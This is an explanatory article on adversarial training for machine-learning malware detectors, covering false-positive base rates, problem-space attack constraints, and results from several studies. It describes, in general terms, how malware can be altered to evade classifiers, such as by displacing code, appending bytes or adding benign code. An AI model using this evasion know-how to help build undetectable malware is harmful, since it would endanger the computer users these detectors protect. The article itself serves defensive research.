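# Adversarial Training for Malware Classifiers: Gains, False Positives and Diminishing Returns

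## How malware classifiers decide and how altered malware escapes them

Malware is software that harms the people whose computers run it, such as ransomware that encrypts their files and demands payment, or a remote access tool that lets an intruder operate the machine. Antivirus products long relied on signatures, which are patterns that match malware somebody has already examined. A signature does little against a file nobody has seen before, so vendors also use malware classifiers, or detectors. These are machine-learning models, trained on many malicious and benign files, that score a file for maliciousness and flag it when the score passes a threshold.

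Attackers can alter a malicious file until its score drops below that threshold. One defence is to add altered malware, labelled malicious, to the training data and retrain the classifier. This can make the classifier harder to fool, though the improvement varies widely, and can also make it flag benign software.

### Reading a file, or running it

Static analysis infers what a program does from its contents on disk, without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program, normally in an isolated environment, and records its behaviour. Security researchers often combine the two, which *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) calls hybrid analysis.

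Static analysis can give a verdict before any malicious code runs, but doing it by hand is slow. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an experienced analyst takes from hours to weeks to analyze a single program, while deployed models must process billions of items a day. A static classifier answers in a fraction of a second but lacks most of the analyst's understanding.

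Some classifiers use hand-made features, which are measurements that experts chose in advance. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a data set of 3.2 million files in which 2,568 numbers describe each Windows program. The numbers include measurements of the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, its header fields, the presence of 76 telltale strings or string patterns, details of its digital signature and the errors a parser reports when opening it. A model such as LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, turns those numbers into a score.

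Other classifiers take a file's raw bytes as input and learn which patterns to look for. MalConv, a neural network used in many studies of attack and defence, reads up to 2 MB of a file. Lucas, Pai and colleagues report in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* that neural networks do about equally well with raw bytes and with extracted features. An attacker's change to a file affects a feature-based model only if it alters one of the features the model measures, whereas a raw-byte model may respond to a change in any byte it reads.

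Both kinds become less accurate over time because malware and benign software change, which makes older training data less representative. This is usually called drift. Joyce and colleagues account for it by training on files from 52 consecutive weeks and testing on files from the following 12 weeks.

### The threshold and the rarity of malware

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious files that the classifier flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a TPR means little without the corresponding FPR. Researchers therefore fix the FPR first. TPR at 0.1% FPR, which Lucas and colleagues describe as a standard metric, is the share of malware caught at the threshold where the classifier flags one benign file in 1,000.

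Their raw-byte classifier reached 96% on this measure before they added any defence. The LightGBM model of Joyce and colleagues reached 94.48% at an FPR of 1%, a limit ten times looser. The two models were tested on different files, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Both figures measure clean performance, meaning how well a detector does on unmodified files.

An FPR of 1% sounds small. Whether it is small depends on how many benign files there are for each malicious one. Suppose that a detector with a TPR of 96% scans 1,000,000 benign files and 1,000 malicious files in a day. It catches 960 of the malicious files and misses 40. The share of its alerts that are false is

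FPR × benign files ÷ (FPR × benign files + TPR × malicious files),

which gives the following results.

| FPR | False alarms a day | Hits a day | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 960 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 960 | 51% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 960 | 84% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 960 | 91% |

At 0.1% FPR, an alert is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. At 0.5%, about five in six alerts are wrong, and even catching all 1,000 malicious files would only lower that share from 84% to 83%. A real detector would catch somewhat more malware at the looser threshold, but at most 40 more files, and it would raise 4,000 more false alarms. At five minutes each, the 5,000 false alarms would take an analyst more than 50 eight-hour shifts to review. Retraining on modified malware can raise the FPR because such malware often resembles benign software, and an increase of a few tenths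 of a percentage point is enough to move a detector from the second row of the table to the third.

Stefan Axelsson made the base-rate argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear understanding of what counts as a low false alarm rate. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) give the example of a detector with 99% TPR at 1% FPR. Where attacks are outnumbered a hundred to one, it produces about 100 false alarms for every 99 hits. They also asked the researchers whose security papers they had reviewed about the problem, and 77% of those who replied agreed that the fallacy is common in the field. The paper recommends reporting precision, the share of alerts that are right, alongside recall, another name for the TPR.

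Even precision counts all false alarms equally, although a false alarm on a file found on almost every machine can do far more harm than one on a rare file.

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released an update that wrongly identified svchost.exe, a core Windows file, as a virus. Microsoft (2010) warned customers that McAfee's software was quarantining the file, and US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) traced the reports to machines running Windows XP Service Pack 3. Those machines restarted repeatedly. They also lost their network connections, as Bruneau (2010) noted in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, so the tool that had distributed the update across company networks could not deliver the repair. According to InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup*, companies and individuals spent the next day fixing thousands of computers.

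A faulty signature caused that failure, not a learned model. But any component that can quarantine files automatically can do the same damage. In a milder case in 2026, Microsoft's Defender quarantined two valid root certificates, which help Windows decide which software and websites to trust. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reported that a later update restored them.

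A missed sample usually starts on one machine, where other defences may still stop it. A wrongly quarantined system file can disable a whole fleet within hours, because the security product itself spreads the error. Some misses are still worse than some false positives, since ransomware that gets through can ruin a company, while a false alarm on an obscure utility may annoy one person. A vendor therefore cannot judge a detector by its FPR alone and has to check which benign files it flags.

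### One layer among several

Static classifiers rarely work alone. Microsoft Defender runs lightweight models on the user's machine that give a verdict within milliseconds, along with specialised models for file types that attackers commonly abuse. A separate engine watches what running processes do, and experts write further rules by hand. According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender also pairs components on the machine with counterparts in the cloud, including behaviour-based machine learning. An attacker has to get past all of these defences, but static analysis is often the first, and a file it blocks never runs.

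A file classifier cannot stop an intruder who brings no malicious file. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* classes 82% of the security company's detections in 2025 as malware-free. Raff and colleagues, some of whom work at CrowdStrike, cite the same report in writing that fewer than 20% of attempted breaches used malware. Even a perfect file classifier would therefore leave most of those intrusions to other defences.

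Newer kinds of AI have not displaced these small, fast models. Raff and colleagues argue that neural networks and generative AI have improved static analysis far less than they have improved language processing and computer vision. They describe a 2025 experiment in which AI agents at Cisco, the networking company, took 46 minutes to analyse one fairly simple piece of malware. Models have improved a good deal since then, and 46 minutes is much less than the day an analyst might take. But it is still too slow for the first scan of every file, which has to finish in milliseconds.

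The first layer can be much weaker against malware that is hard to catch. Joyce and colleagues gathered 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products had detected on first submission. They measured their general LightGBM classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.57 when the initially undetected files were used as the malware.

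Part of that fall comes from the higher proportion of benign files in the harder test set, which has nearly 50 for each malicious file, while the ordinary set has equal numbers of each. But the classifier scored 0.90 on malware from families absent from its training data, in a test where malware was even rarer, so the initially undetected files are also harder to classify. Joyce and colleagues chose these files because they initially went undetected, and nobody knows how many escaped because they were deliberately altered and how many were simply new.

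### Why an altered program still works

A modified sample is a malicious file that someone has changed, or a changed version of the list of numbers that represents the file in the model. Its label is still malicious. A modified sample is an adversarial example if the changes were chosen to make a particular model classify it as benign. The attack success rate is the share of attacked malicious files that the model classifies as benign.

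Such changes are possible because programs with different bytes can behave identically. Program files contain regions that the processor never executes, different sequences of instructions can compute the same result, and a program can carry material that it never uses. An attacker who changes a file only in these ways can alter the classifier's input without altering the program's behaviour. However, Lucas and colleagues point out that changing a single byte without careful regard for the others would probably make the whole program useless.

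Images are much easier to alter without breaking them than programs are. Every pixel has a brightness between 0 and 255, any combination of values is a valid picture, and a slightly brighter pixel looks almost the same to a person. An attacker can compute the gradient, the direction in which small changes move the classifier's output fastest, and shift all the pixels slightly in that direction. This fails with a program because two neighbouring byte values can stand for unrelated instructions, and an instruction can't be adjusted by a small amount the way brightness can.

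The perturbation budget is the limit on how much of a sample an attacker may change. For images, it is usually a bound on the total change in pixel values, small enough that a person would not notice. For malware, researchers limit the change to a number of features or a percentage of the file's size, and neither has much to do with what a person would notice. These limits are conventions for experiments, and real attackers can exceed them.

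### Feature space and problem space

The numbers a model takes as input make up the feature space, and the program files make up the problem space. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes how they relate. A feature mapping φ turns a program z into a list of numbers x, so that φ(z) = x. An attacker in feature space looks for a change δ that makes the classifier label x + δ benign. This is often easy when the attacker has the model's gradient, but it produces only a list of numbers, not a program.

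To do any harm the attacker needs a working program z′ with those numbers, and for software there is generally no way to run φ backwards. Many different programs can share one list of numbers, and some lists belong to no program at all. Nor can the attacker always change one feature by itself. A program that gains a new function call also needs valid parameters for the call and whatever code the call depends on, and these additions move other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned changes side-effect features and write them as η, so that the real program ends up at

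φ(z′) = x + δ + η.

The attacker usually cannot calculate η in advance, and it may raise or lower the score. A successful attack in feature space is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a successful attack in problem space. It would be sufficient if the attacker could set every feature to any permitted value by editing the program, as is roughly possible with the pixels of an image.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that a problem-space attack must meet. The first is the set of available transformations, meaning the changes that the attacker can make automatically. An attacker may be limited to additions, because adding to a program is often safe where removing something might break it. The second is preserved semantics, which means that the altered program must still do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so the practical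 substitute is to run tests that both versions must pass, such as giving the same output for the same input.

The third requirement, plausibility, is the least exact. The altered file should look like a normal program to a person who inspects it, which is hard to check without asking someone to look. Finally, the changes must survive preprocessing, the cleaning and filtering that a defender may apply before the model sees the file. An attack that depends on code that never runs will fail if the defender removes such code. In a longer version of the work, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) recast this last requirement as an absence of artifacts, meaning traces that reveal the alteration.

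A modified sample is realizable if it corresponds to a working program that could exist and would survive preprocessing. Pierazzi and colleagues found that earlier attacks on Android malware detectors failed this requirement because they left traces that simple checks could spot or relied on additions that preprocessing could remove, such as unused permissions. Using 170,000 Android apps, they built an attack that met all four constraints and evaded both a well-known detector and a hardened version of it. Producing an altered app took a few minutes on average.

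### Three ways to train on altered malware

Random augmentation trains the classifier on samples changed at random. Adversarial retraining makes one batch of adversarial examples, adds it to the training set and trains the classifier again. Adversarial training makes new adversarial examples against the current model throughout training. It aims to keep the model's error low even on the worst change the attack can find within its budget.

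Researchers often use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) treat retraining as a simpler method related to adversarial training, but many writers call both "adversarial training". Lucas and colleagues also count random augmentation among their adversarial training methods, so a detector labeled "adversarially trained" may have been trained with any of the three.

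## The retraining procedure and the choice of modified samples

Adversarial training repeats three steps: the defender alters some malware until the current classifier misses it, trains the classifier on the altered samples, and then looks for alterations that still evade detection. Adversarial retraining performs these steps once.

### The loop, step by step

The defender starts with malware that the classifier already detects, since a file that it misses can go into the training data unmodified. Galovic, Bosansky and Lisy (2021) follow this rule in *Improving Robustness of Malware Classifiers using Adversarial Strings*. They search for an altered version of a sample only if the model classifies the original correctly, and a misclassified sample contributes only its ordinary error.

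An attack algorithm then looks for a version of the file with a lower score, within the perturbation budget. If the model has a gradient, the algorithm can follow it. A genetic algorithm makes many variants, keeps the ones that score lowest and recombines them. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which change to make next, and receives a reward when the score drops or the file evades detection.

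Each modified program needs checking, since the change may have broken it. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) used a genetic attack called AIMED, which runs every altered Windows program in an isolated environment to see whether it still works. Processing one file took a minute or two.

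The alternative is to allow only changes that are safe by design. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) harden Android detectors by training them on malware with self-contained pieces of code from benign apps added. They worked out in advance how each piece changes the features, so the search can run on lists of features, and every list it produces still corresponds to an app that could be built.

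The altered sample keeps its malicious label. The label is correct only if the program still does harm, which is another reason for the check. If a change has broken the program, training on it teaches the classifier to flag something harmless.

Next, the defender mixes the altered samples with unaltered ones. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, trained on batches of 16 files, replacing the malicious files in each batch with altered versions and leaving the benign files alone. Dyrmishi and colleagues kept all the original malware and added 1,500 altered files to a training set of about 12,300, so roughly one in nine training files was altered.

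A neural network learns from the new samples by adjusting its parameters a little after each batch. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, doesn't learn in small steps, so the defender retrains it on the enlarged training set.

The loop then repeats, because the updated model has different weaknesses. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) ran 15 rounds. They trained a new attacking agent from scratch each time, since agents from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained model. McFadden and colleagues also ran 15 rounds. When they kept the amount of searching per round fixed, the number of new adversarial examples collapsed after the fifth round, so they doubled the attacking agent's training every five rounds.

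This searching takes a lot of computation. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite an estimate that adversarial training of a neural network takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training. They also describe a compromise that takes less, adversarial fine-tuning, in which the model first trains on ordinary data and adversarial examples are added only in the last passes.

Benign files usually go through the retraining loop unaltered because, as Al-Dujaili and colleagues explain, people who write benign software have no interest in getting it flagged. They note, however, that an attacker might plant doctored benign files in the training data to corrupt the next model. The training loop of Galovic and colleagues perturbs correctly classified samples of either class. When only malware is altered, the altered samples all push the model towards flagging more files.

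### What the training minimises

The usual objective for adversarial training, which malware researchers took over from work on images, has one optimisation inside another:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_x′∈S(x) L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here x is the list of features describing a file, and y is its label, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. D is the distribution the files come from, and E is the average over it. θ is the set of the model's adjustable parameters. S(x) is the set of permitted versions of x, including x itself, and x′ is one of them. The loss L is close to zero when the model is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong.

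The attacker solves the inner max by finding the permitted version of a file with the highest loss. The defender solves the outer min by choosing parameters that keep this highest loss low on average. For a benign file that nobody alters, S(x) contains only x, so the inner max is just the loss on x.

The perturbation budget is part of the definition of S(x). When the features are yes/no values, Bostani and colleagues allow at most ε of them to differ between x and x′. A malware defender also has to exclude changes that would break the program, which this limit does not do.

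The worst x′ depends on θ, so it can change with every update. Danskin's theorem lets the defender hold x′ fixed and take an ordinary training step on it, provided the search has found the single worst version. Galovic and colleagues point out that a practical search can't guarantee that it has found the maximum or that there is only one. A stronger attack gets closer to the true maximum and gives a better training step.

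Some defenders deliberately stop searching before they reach the worst case. To protect performance on unmodified samples, Dyrmishi and colleagues ended each search in one experiment as soon as it found a version that fooled the model.

A defender who also wants the model to keep learning from the original files can replace the loss for each altered file with a weighted sum:

λ · L(θ, x′, y) + (1 − λ) · L(θ, x, y)

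The weight λ ranges from 0, which gives ordinary training, to 1, where the model learns only from the modified version. Galovic and colleagues add the two parts with equal weight, which corresponds to λ = ½. Al-Dujaili and colleagues replace all the malware in each batch with modified versions, which corresponds to λ = 1 for malicious files. In adversarial retraining, the share of modified samples in the training set has much the same effect as λ.

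### One step worked by hand

Al-Dujaili and colleagues illustrate S(x) with a detector that reads only three yes/no features. The first is common in malware, and the other two are common in benign software. An attacker can add features but not remove them, so the permitted versions of a malicious file with the features [1,0,0] are [1,0,0], [1,1,0], [1,0,1] and [1,1,1].

Suppose that the detector computes

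z = 3x₁ − x₂ − 1.5x₃ − 1

and turns z into a score p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), flagging the file if p is above 0.5. These weights are invented for the illustration. The loss on a malicious file is −ln p, which grows as the score falls.

| Version | z | Score p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,0,0] | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| [1,1,0] | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| [1,0,1] | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| [1,1,1] | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

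The detector flags the original file but misses the modified version [1,1,1], which has the highest loss. Retraining therefore uses this version with the label "malicious".

For this kind of model, a gradient step of size 1 on a malicious sample adds 1 − p to the constant and to the weight of every feature that is present. Here 1 − p is 0.62 and all three features are present, so the detector becomes

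z = 3.62x₁ − 0.38x₂ − 0.88x₃ − 0.38.

The score of [1,1,1] rises from 0.38 to 0.88, and the other three versions now score above 0.9. The first feature raises the score more than before, and the two benign-looking features lower it less.

The step also raises the score of a benign file with the features [0,1,1] from 0.03 to 0.16. Including that file in the same batch reduces the increase in the constant and in the weights of its two features, but only by 0.03 each, because the model classifies the file almost perfectly before the update. This correction grows as the file's score rises, which is why the batch needs clean benign files.

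With λ = ½, the step is smaller. The score of [1,1,1] rises only to 0.70, and the benign file scores 0.08 instead of 0.16. A tighter budget would also weaken the step. If the attacker could add only one feature, the worst permitted version would be [1,0,1]. The detector already flags that version, and training on it would leave the second feature's weight unchanged.

A file that lacks k features has 2^k permitted versions, so it is easy to try every version when there are only three features. Al-Dujaili and colleagues used 22,761 features, one for each Windows function that a program might call, so trying them all was infeasible. Instead, they followed the gradient for 50 steps.

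### Real programs or cheap numbers

In the worked example, any list of features that kept the original ones was acceptable. Real feature sets have more rules. For example, one feature might count the functions a program imports, while thousands of others each record whether it imports a particular function. No program could have 40 of those set to "yes" and a count of 12.

The defender can ignore such rules and change the numbers directly, or respect them and make realizable samples, which takes much longer. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 0.002 seconds per sample for projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes repeated steps along the gradient and returns to the permitted range whenever a step goes outside it. AIMED, which makes realizable samples, took 45.3 seconds on average. At those rates, 1,500 samples take three seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED. The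 realistic method also takes more engineering, because altering and running live malware requires an isolated machine.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether the samples that take little compute to generate could serve the same purpose. They collected 17,584 Windows files, half of them malicious. Half of the benign files were packed, with their code compressed or encrypted until run, so that the model would be less likely to treat packing itself as a sign of malware. They extracted 24,222 static features from each file and trained a random forest.

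They then altered 1,500 malicious files by each of four methods, retrained the forest separately on each set, and attacked every version with AIMED. The four methods were PGD, AIMED, and two forms of MoEvA2, a genetic search in feature space. Only one form of MoEvA2 followed rules about valid features, such as the rule on import counts.

| Samples added | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on malware altered by AIMED |
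|---|---|---|
| None | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 91.20% | 95.24% |

Retraining helped only when the modified samples were working programs. Using these samples cut the share of altered malware that got through from about 24% to 5% and raised clean accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The other samples were easier to make, but increasing their number from 1,500 to 6,000 did not change accuracy against AIMED.

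The samples from MoEvA2 with rules were not useful here, although all of them satisfied the rules that the researchers had written down and each took 36 seconds to make, nearly as long as one from AIMED. A sample can satisfy all the known rules even if no program with its features exists.

The comparison favours AIMED because the forest trained on AIMED's samples was then tested against AIMED again. The attacks also differed in how far they moved each sample. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured this as a multiple of the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified benign file, and the average was 0.02 for PGD and 42.26 for AIMED. A decision tree compares each feature with a cut-off, so a change too small to cross any cut-off doesn't affect its output. PGD also followed the gradient of a separate neural network, because a random forest has none. PGD's samples may therefore have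 failed partly because they were changed too little or designed against the wrong model, and not only because they described impossible programs.

### When impossible samples help

Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested detectors that look for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, in records of network traffic. They trained neural networks on three sets of such records and attacked these detectors with FENCE, a method that respects the rules of network traffic. Training on PGD's samples, which take little compute to generate, raised accuracy against FENCE to 100% on all three data sets, even though none of those samples obeyed the rules. Training on FENCE's own samples gave the same result.

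The third task was text classification. The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms, and the low-compute attack introduced misspellings. Training on misspellings gave some protection against synonyms, but much less than training on synonyms did. The table compares one data set from each task. Similarity of direction is the cosine between the changes that the low-compute and realistic attacks make to the same sample. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions.

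| Task | Similarity of direction | Accuracy under realistic attack, untreated | After cheap samples | After realistic samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0.88 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic samples help if they move in the same direction as realistic ones, about as far, and through the same features. In the botnet data, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which secure web traffic uses. In the malware data, PGD changed almost every feature a little. MoEvA2 changed only features that record how often byte values occur. AIMED changed those and many features for imported functions.

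This explanation is plausible, though it came after the results and rests on three tasks. Direction alone does not explain the film review results, because the two attacks moved in almost the same direction there too. The misspelled reviews lay closer together in the model's internal representation than the reviews with synonyms, so they covered less of the region that the model had to defend.

The three-feature detector shows why an impossible sample can be useful. Suppose that no real program could have both the second and third features, which makes [1,1,1] impossible. Training on it still raised the scores of two possible samples, [1,1,0] from 0.73 to 0.95 and [1,0,1] from 0.62 to 0.91. The impossible sample helped because it used the same features as the real threats.

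It can also do harm. The same step raised the score of a benign file with the features [0,1,0] from 0.12 to 0.32. If real attackers never added the second feature, that increase would have brought no protection. If they relied on a fourth feature absent from the sample, the step would not have changed its weight. Bostani and colleagues suggest that unrealizable samples may distort the boundary between the classes in this way, although in their Android experiments the benefit of realizable samples also depended on the model and its features.

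### Simulating only the changes that attackers can make

An attacker has to produce a working file, but a defender can train on a realizable sample that has only the features a working program would have. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built their method, AutoRobust, on this difference.

The researchers hardened a dynamic-analysis model from a widely used commercial antivirus product. Its input is a report of what a program did when it ran, including the files and registry keys it touched (the registry is the database in which Windows keeps its settings), the commands it executed and the system functions it looked up. The researchers collected 26,200 Windows programs, about two thirds of them malicious, and ran each for 150 seconds on a virtual machine without a network connection.

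They then set out which changes to a report an attacker could cause by altering the program. The attacker can add entries in every category, because a program can always do something extra. The attacker can also replace entries everywhere except in the list of system functions, where a replacement might break the program. They ruled out removing entries because this would generally require rewriting the source code. If the agent renames a file, the method renames it throughout the report, since a real program that wrote to one file and then executed another would no longer work.

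The researchers estimated that running a real program after every change would have taken about seven years on their equipment, whereas editing the reports took 45 hours. To confirm that malware could behave as the edited reports described, they modified the monitoring software to make the same kinds of changes while malware was running, and checked a few cases by hand.

For comparison, the researchers also trained the model on ordinary gradient-based samples, which they generated without accounting for the limits on what a program can do. They then trained new agents to attack each version of the model on programs it had not seen.

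| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

The budgets were large, given that an average report has about 1,000 entries. Gradient-based training barely helped at the smaller budget and lowered the attack success rate by about eight percentage points at the larger one. AutoRobust almost eliminated successful attacks.

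Clean accuracy rose by 0.1 points under both methods. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues think the extra training may have worked as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting accidents of the data. The original model did not get the 15 extra rounds of training, so the comparison can't show that the altered samples caused the rise. Accuracy also combines false positives and false negatives, so it could stay steady even if false positives rose slightly.

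The near-zero attack success rate was measured against new agents that had the same list of permitted changes as the agents that supplied the training samples, using malware from only three families. The researchers prove that if the best possible attacker with a given list succeeds with probability 1 − p, the model resists changes from that list with probability p. But an agent that fails in an experiment may not be the best possible attacker. The result also does not cover attackers who can also remove entries, for instance by rewriting the source code.

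Even so, this is stronger evidence against unrestricted gradient samples than the random forest provides. It comes from a different kind of model with a different kind of input data, and the gradient-based training used the model's own gradient.

### File names or the numbers behind them

Galovic and colleagues compared two ways of altering the same input, one more realistic than the other. Their classifier classifies a program by the names of the files it opens or creates while running. Malware authors often randomise or alter these names, so the defender has good reason to train on variations.

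A neural network called an encoder first turns each name into 128 numbers, its latent representation. A second network, the decoder, turns such numbers back into a name. There are two ways to make an adversarial example. The first, which takes less computation, is to shift the 128 numbers until the classifier gives the wrong answer and then train on the shifted numbers. The second also decodes the shifted numbers into a name and encodes that name again, and the sample counts only if the classifier is still wrong.

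Encoding the decoded file name again matters because the decoder does not exactly reverse the encoder. Shifted numbers can fool the classifier even when decoding them into a name and encoding that name gives slightly different numbers that do not. Training on the original shifted numbers then corrects an error that no file name would have caused.

Galovic and colleagues trained seven classifiers of each type. Their data came from an antivirus vendor, and the test files were dated later than the training files. They attacked the classifiers with altered names made to fool the untreated classifier or one of the two hardened types. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each hardened classifier resisted.

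| Classifier used to make the attack | Trained on shifted numbers | Trained on written-out names |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 89.95% | 95.20% |
| Trained on shifted numbers | 65.43% | 90.95% |
| Trained on written-out names | 76.84% | 85.05% |

The classifier trained on names did better in every row. The gap is widest in the middle row, where the classifier trained on shifted numbers missed about a third of the attacks designed against its own type.

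Both methods reduced clean accuracy, from 93.59% to 91.84% for shifted numbers and 91.18% for names. The difference between the two methods is within the variation between runs. When the researchers strengthened the perturbations until both retrained classifiers resisted about 98% of attacks made against the untreated classifier, clean accuracy fell to 88.0% for names and 82.2% for shifted numbers. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

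Nobody ran malware with the new written-out names, so the modified samples were not shown to be working programs. A program that needs a particular system file can't simply use a misspelled name instead. Partial realism was enough to produce the gain, since the defender only had to make sure that the classifier could actually receive the altered input.

### Realizable samples also need variety

Two sets of realizable samples can give very different protection. McFadden and colleagues hardened seven types of Android detector using two attacks that drew on the same collection of benign code. One attack always added the piece that lowered the detector's score most, so it kept reusing a small part of the collection. The other was a reinforcement-learning agent, and the researchers saved every successful sample it made while it was learning, which gave them many different versions of each malicious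 app.

After 15 rounds, they attacked each hardened detector with both methods. The detectors trained on the agent's varied samples let through 9.9% of the agent's attacks and 16.3% of the other method's. Those trained on the narrow set let through 62.4% of the agent's attacks and 35.6% of the other method's. Every sample in both sets was realizable by design, so the difference came from how much of the range of possible changes each set covered.

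Training on the varied samples widened coverage but lowered the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 5.6 points in the first month of testing, compared with 3.1 points for the narrow samples. Over three years, as drift set in, both groups of hardened detectors did slightly better on average than the untreated ones, and those trained on varied samples did best.

Varied adversarial examples can be hard to obtain. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that the number of successful variants of a given malicious file varies by attack and may be zero. A defender with few original files, as at the start of a new malware campaign, can't decide in advance how many adversarial examples to add or how diverse they will be.

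Computation is a further limit for models that read raw bytes, because both training and testing require many adversarial examples (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*). One way to reduce it is to train on a weaker version of the attack. According to CPS-VO's *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023), this made most models more robust to the full attack, and training with guided changes helped against the strongest attacks, while training with random changes did not.

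However varied the training samples are, they don't protect a detector against changes that the defender left out. McFadden and colleagues repeated their experiment with only half of the benign code available for training. The detectors trained on varied samples let through 8.7% of attacks when the attacking agent was limited to the same half, and 91.3% when it could use the whole collection.

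## How much retraining helps, and where the gains shrink

In an early experiment with Android malware, a little retraining helped slightly, but more did harm. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, trained neural networks on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. Their attack could add up to 20 features to a malicious app, all in the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and the permissions it requests. After these additions, their main network design missed about 64% of the malware it had previously detected.

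They then trained networks of this design a little further on 20, 100 or 250 adversarial examples, mixed with benign apps, and attacked them again. For a network first trained on batches in which 30% of the apps were malicious, the attack success rate fell from 73% to 67% with 100 adversarial examples but rose to as much as 79% with 250. For a network first trained on batches with equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, only the set of 250 helped, lowering the rate from 69% to 68%.

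*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) cites this result as a reason to control the number of adversarial examples carefully, since more than 100 left the network more vulnerable. The cited experiment was too small to establish such a limit, because the extra training was one epoch on a single batch rather than the usual full pass through the training data. The starting attack success rate of 73% is also uncertain, because Grosse and colleagues' table of undefended networks lists 63% for the same design and the same share of malware. They don't explain the difference, which is larger than the six-point improvement. In later Android experiments, more modified samples kept helping in some cases.

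### A larger test on Windows programs

Lucas and colleagues presented a far larger experiment at the USENIX Security conference in 2023, using 278,316 Windows programs, about half of them malicious. They called a file malicious if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it and benign if none did, and left out the rest. That makes the files easier to classify than the ones a vendor receives, so the TPRs below are probably higher than a vendor would get. This affects comparisons between training methods less.

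They took a MalConv network already trained on these files and continued its training in batches of eight, with four original files and four altered ones. A full pass through the training data took 55,000 batches, so it used 220,000 altered files. They made the altered files from a pool of 69,743 malicious and 31,421 benign programs, and each kept its correct label. They saved the model after 10,000, 25,000 and 55,000 batches and attacked each saved version.

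The experiment covered three kinds of change:

- **Code displacement** moves blocks of instructions elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect.
- **Instruction rewriting** replaces or reorders instructions without changing what they compute.
- **Appended bytes** are data at the end of the file that the program never runs.

For displacement and appended bytes, the perturbation budget was 1%, 3% or 5% of the file's size. The attack success rates below are averages over these three budgets unless a budget is named. Rewriting leaves the file's size unchanged and has no such budget.

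Each test used the same 100 malicious files, none of them in the training data. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and could go over each file up to 200 times looking for useful changes. An attack succeeded if the file's final score was below the threshold at which the model flags 0.1% of benign files. Lucas and colleagues recalculated this threshold for every model, so all the detectors have the same false positive rate. If retraining makes benign files score higher, the result is a lower true positive rate.

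Each attack was run five times, which averages out luck in the search but can't correct for an unrepresentative sample of 100 files. A success rate of 13% on 100 files has a margin of error of about seven points, so a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is more robust.

Before retraining, displacement succeeded in 90% of attempts, appended bytes in 84% and rewriting in 26%.

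### Random changes and guided changes

Training on randomly displaced code reduced the success rate of displacement attacks from 90% to 78%, while training on code displaced with guidance from the model's gradient reduced it to 13%. Both methods made the same kind of change, with up to five passes over each file, so the difference comes from the gradient guidance.

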